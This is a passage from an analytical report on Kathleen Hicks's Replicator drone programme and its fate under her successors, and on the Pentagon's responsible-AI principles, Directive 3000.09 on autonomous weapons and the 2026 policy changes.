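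Hicks replied that announcing the goal might deter China, while releasing the details would help it. Within days of the launch, Chinese state television broadcast a programme about Replicator that featured a hologram of her. She also said that officials had given Congress nearly 40 briefings by the summer of 2024, many of which Kumar led or attended for DIU. The briefings answer the complaint that Congress wasn't kept informed, but they don't help outsiders check the results. Some of the pressure for openness came from DIU itself, which wanted to name more systems than the Pentagon allowed, because it was trying to win the confidence of private companies.

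Other critics thought Replicator too small. By Hicks and Sherman's own account, Iran, Ukraine and Russia now each make tens of thousands of attritable systems a month. Hicks always presented Replicator as a first step, and in March 2024 she predicted that the services would invest much more once it had lowered the barriers. Michael Horowitz, who had advised her on whether the goal was feasible, later calculated with two colleagues at the Council on Foreign Relations that the July 2025 law put at least $7.7 billion into "precise mass", his term for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. That gives her prediction some support, but the war in Ukraine was also pushing Congress to fund such weapons, so it's hard to say how much of the spending Replicator brought about.

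The charge that Hicks chose immature systems is only partly fair. The Army was already using the Switchblade 600, which dated from 2020, and both surveillance drones were on DIU's list of models approved for military use. The software for controlling many drones together was much less advanced. At the November 2023 session, a reporter told Hicks that one maker of uncrewed boats could have 500 of them follow each other in formation "tomorrow" but was a long way from the more complex behaviour the Pentagon wanted. She agreed that software was the key and said it could improve quickly. The Wall Street Journal's report suggests that it did not improve quickly enough. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, objected to the haste, calling Replicator a "mad dash for Silicon Valley's AI weapons", Axios reported.

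### Could the Pentagon do it again?

Haley and colleagues interviewed 29 people in Congress, the Pentagon, industry and universities to find out whether Replicator could be repeated. They name four main difficulties: moving money between accounts, resistance from the military services, maintaining the drones and their software, and a shortage of places to test them. Test ranges built for crewed aircraft were poorly suited to testing swarms or realistic jamming. Security rules and limited bandwidth prevented companies from updating the software remotely, so their technicians had to travel to the drones.

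The study also explains why drones can be fielded long after they are delivered. A service has to train people, write tactics and arrange spare parts before a new drone is of much use. The services learned of Replicator late, which delayed their planning. Hicks's secrecy before the launch may well have been necessary, but it also slowed fielding. She evidently learned from this, because when the Pentagon chose a second focus for Replicator in 2024, she involved the services in the choice and personally called each service secretary before the launch.

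The students put Hicks's own involvement first among the reasons for Replicator's success. Several interviewees said she was important in setting the requirement, finding the money and getting contracts signed, and the students conclude that buying at this speed would have been difficult, "if not impossible", without her. This supports Thornberry's point about how much Replicator relied on her and casts doubt on her promise of a repeatable method. The students recommend consulting the services earlier than Hicks did and giving Replicator its own budget, which it lacked at launch.

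The authors were close to their subject. Michael Harteveldt had worked for DIU's deputy director the previous summer, Richard Haley was a serving Navy officer, and Ethan Kessler had been an intern at Indo-Pacific Command. They thank Kumar and DIU's staff. The Belfer Center programme that published the study also published Hicks and Sherman's history, and Hicks is now a senior fellow at the center. These ties make the students' criticisms more persuasive than their praise, and they mean that the study and the history don't independently confirm each other.

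### What her successors did with it

Replicator 2, the second focus, was defence against small drones. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, chose it in September 2024 to protect important bases and concentrations of troops. Its 24-month schedule would begin only when Congress provided money, a sensible change after the first round's funding troubles. In August 2025 Hegseth moved its resources to the new counter-drone Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which reports to the deputy secretary. The task force announced its "first Replicator 2 purchase" in January 2026, so this part of Hicks's programme continued under its own name.

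The original drone programme moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new unit under Special Operations Command, in the autumn of 2025. An opinion article, Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), says that the Pentagon dissolved Replicator because it was "limping along" without a permanent home or steady funding. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had said in September 2025 that "Replicator will continue". Both are partly right, because DAWG took over Replicator's purpose and the systems on order, but not its name or management.

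It is less clear what happened to DISG. The students, who submitted their study in May 2025 and updated it that August, say it was still meeting quarterly. Hicks and Sherman don't cover it after January 2025. By autumn 2025, both of DISG's Replicator projects had moved to organisations with their own commanders.

DAWG received $226 million for fiscal 2026, less than half of what Hicks had planned for Replicator each year. For 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion, which DefenseScoop (2026) calculated as an increase of more than 24,000 percent. That percentage exaggerates the change. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request covered "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. That amount included $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems and $14.4 billion to defend against them, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for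 mass drone production, Hegseth says*.

DAWG may not get most of it. The administration put only $1 billion in the regular budget and sought the rest through reconciliation, a separate legislative procedure that looked increasingly unlikely to succeed by September 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). If it fails, DAWG would have about as much for one year as Hicks planned to spend in two. Its director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, said he was worried about losing momentum and declined to discuss individual programmes because all of DAWG's systems are classified. In October Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation. Oliverio treats this as separate from the budget request, but the two sums probably overlap.

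Drone Dominance, the administration's best-known drone programme, is similar to Replicator but not really a continuation of it. It aims to buy about 340,000 small drones for combat units over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each. That is more than a hundred times as many drones as Hicks planned to buy for the same money. They are much simpler than most of the weapons she chose and can't do the same job over the long distances of the Pacific. Hicks and Sherman believe Replicator laid the foundation for such programmes. It probably made large drone orders easier to imagine, but Drone Dominance has its own design, funding and customers.

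Hegseth has also moved away from Hicks's method. She left the buying to the services because she thought a central task force might deliver drones quickly but would change little in the offices that buy most equipment. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would both buy and use drones and have some of the powers of a military service. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed a four-star command for robot warfare in its defence bill, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Hegseth's version still needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to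 fuse and enhance military drone ops*.

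## Rules for responsible AI and autonomous weapons

Hicks argued that the Pentagon could field AI quickly and still set careful limits on it. She made this case most fully on 29 October 2024, in a recorded speech to the Responsible AI in Defense Forum, which CDAO hosted for officials, companies and researchers. In *Remarks of Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen H. Hicks* (Hicks, 2024), she said the Pentagon had worked hard "to be a global leader in establishing responsible policies" for military AI and autonomy, and that its AI was "more resilient and effective than ever" as a result. She added that other US agencies, allies and leading technology companies now used the Pentagon's guidelines and toolkits.

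Hicks reasoned that people use AI effectively only where they can trust it. If troops doubt a system, they will avoid it, so thorough testing and clear limits should speed up adoption. She told a technology audience in February 2024 that the Pentagon needed both speed and safety, Inside Defense reported. That March, she cited a commitment to "responsible-use values and ideals" as one reason the United States led China in AI, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI* (2024).

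Hicks cited no test results to show that the Pentagon's AI had become more resilient. Her claim to world leadership in policy has better support, but others had laid much of the groundwork. Michael Horowitz, whose office later oversaw the revision of Directive 3000.09, called the 2012 original "in many ways the world's first policy statement on autonomous weapon systems", according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

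### From five principles to 64 tasks

The Pentagon adopted its five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, during Trump's first term. Staff are to remain responsible for the AI they develop and use and, under the "equitable" principle, to take deliberate steps against unintended bias. AI must be traceable, so that the relevant staff understand how it works and can audit its data and methods. It must be reliable, with defined uses and testing for those uses throughout its life. It must also be governable, so that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off.

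Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a May 2021 memo, writing of the need for "a trusted ecosystem", MeriTalk reported. The memo set six priorities: governance, troops' trust, how the Pentagon develops and buys AI, checking requirements, cooperation with outsiders, and the workforce. A year later the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided these into 64 lines of effort, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. CDAO was to supply guidance and policy, while the military services and agencies were to carry out and staff the work assigned to them. One of the first efforts they completed was naming officials to lead the rest.

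The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration sets out norms but has no legal force. By October 2024 "almost 60 nations", including the United States, had endorsed it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use*. That is a respectable diplomatic result, but the number of endorsements doesn't show whether any military changed its conduct. It is also weak evidence of the U.S. position today, because a new administration can ignore the declaration without formally withdrawing from it.

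### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive has more practical force than the principles because it names the officials who must approve a weapon. Hicks signed the current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

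The central rule of DoD Directive 3000.09 is that a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

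The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each target, however. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined. There is a case for that, since a ship's crew under missile attack can't deliberate as long as the operator of a drone over a town, but it leaves the Pentagon to judge whether it has met its own standard. The directive also explicitly accepts some risk, defining minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" rather than avoiding all danger by never firing.

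Weapons that select their own targets generally need two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research, and the reviewers look for evidence instead of plans. For example, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets change substantially, it must go through both reviews again.

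Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
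- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. As deputy secretary, Hicks could therefore waive it for Replicator's weapons, even though she had staked her reputation on fielding them quickly. The Pentagon does not discuss individual reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether she ever granted a waiver.

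### A drone that picks its own target

An operator using a loitering munition such as the Switchblade 600 might watch its video feed, mark a particular tank and order an attack. The drone may then track the tank and steer the final dive by itself, but it is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target. It goes through ordinary testing, legal review and procurement without the senior reviews.

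Suppose the operator launches the same drone over a valley, programmed to destroy any tank of a certain model. The drone searches, recognises one and attacks. The operator has chosen a type of target, which the directive distinguishes from a specific group such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". This drone is therefore autonomous and needs approval before development and again before fielding. Letting the operator watch and call off the attack would not exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence.

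The two drones could be physically identical. If a software update adds the second mode, the drone needs senior review even if troops mostly use the first. Commanders may not make such a change on their own. To apply the rule, the Pentagon must therefore track what each software version can do, which is harder than counting drones.

### Too permissive or too slow?

Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revision showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but called it "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. The group and Harvard's human rights clinic warned that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop (Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*). They also criticised the United States and other military powers for resisting negotiations on a binding treaty.

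Horowitz didn't dispute the point about permission. He told reporters in January 2023 that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. In his view, the directive set requirements, and the update made them clearer to people inside and outside the Pentagon. Hicks said the update would help the United States remain the global leader in safety as well as in developing and deploying new systems (Edwards, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive*). Both sides read the text in much the same way but disagree over whether governments should ban some weapons outright, which a stricter approval process wouldn't settle.

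The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. In January 2023, an official told civil society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons. Human Rights Watch also wanted to know who decides whether a weapon needs review, which the directive only partly settles. It says Pentagon procurement rules must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, and a new working group can advise on the question, but only when a military service or agency asks. That autumn, officials were still refusing to say which weapons had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

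*Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) raised the possibility that Replicator would force the Pentagon to make choices about lethal autonomy that it had so far avoided. The surveillance drones bought under Replicator fall outside the directive if they carry no weapons, and attack drones such as the Switchblade 600 would need senior review only in a version that could choose its own targets. The Pentagon never said publicly whether it was buying such a version. Hicks had told reporters to judge Replicator partly on whether officials could explain how they had reduced the risks, but officials gave the public too little information to judge that.

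Others have worried that the rules would slow weapons development. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a full-page flowchart, which could look intimidating to officials developing robotic weapons. But advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the flowchart and the working group made the process easier to follow without adding major new limits. Soon after the revision's release, Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, published *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), an annotated guide to the new text.

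No public evidence shows that a senior review delayed or stopped a weapon. Horowitz confirmed in 2022 that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full process, so the review itself can't have held anything up in its first decade. Developers may still have avoided designs that would need it, which would leave little trace. Haley and colleagues found four main difficulties with Replicator, and the weapons review was not among them, which is some further evidence that it did not slow development. The lack of cases also weakens the argument for the directive, since nobody outside the Pentagon can point to a dangerous weapon that it caught.

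### What remains in force

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted. No new version had appeared publicly by early December, so the text Hicks signed seems to remain in force during the review.

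A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the pace. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and argued that the United States could lose access to bases abroad because of such incidents. That would give adversaries a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing these incidents, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

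Some analysts want changes for other reasons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would address a real gap, because the directive focuses on weapons, but software outside them can also influence whom the military attacks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more limited update.

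Congress may put much of Hicks's policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, completed in June, would codify the 2023 review process and the human-judgment standard, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would define the standard to require that people be able to supervise a weapon and intervene, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected its targets. A new database would record failures and near misses. But the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and it relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

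Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 departs further from Hicks's approach. It keeps the term "responsible AI", but GAO found that it ties the term to using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth also ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Lawfulness is a looser standard than Hicks's, because the ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 add requirements beyond the law. Both are Pentagon policies, so the Pentagon can rewrite them.

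The change led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic in February and March. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Just Security connects the dispute to the directive's definitions of autonomy. Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than Hicks's policy, which allows fully autonomous weapons once senior officials approve them.

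The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* still listed Hicks's 2022 plan among the Pentagon's strategies in June 2026. But *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts remained unfinished in April. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a lapse that began while Hicks was still in office. Officials said that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the division from organising meetings.

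In the summer of 2025, GAO also asked ten Pentagon organisations about one AI project each. All ten had taken at least one step on governance, but four said no requirements for their project matched the responsible-AI tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The projects included target-recognition technology, according to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole Pentagon, which had reported 378 uses of AI and probably had more.

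Hicks argued that responsibility speeds adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar case to Oliverio, saying that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". Yet the Pentagon has expanded its use of AI in 2026 with most of the division's posts empty, which suggests that adoption can outpace the safeguards. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but CDAO officials thought the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while it was being restructured.
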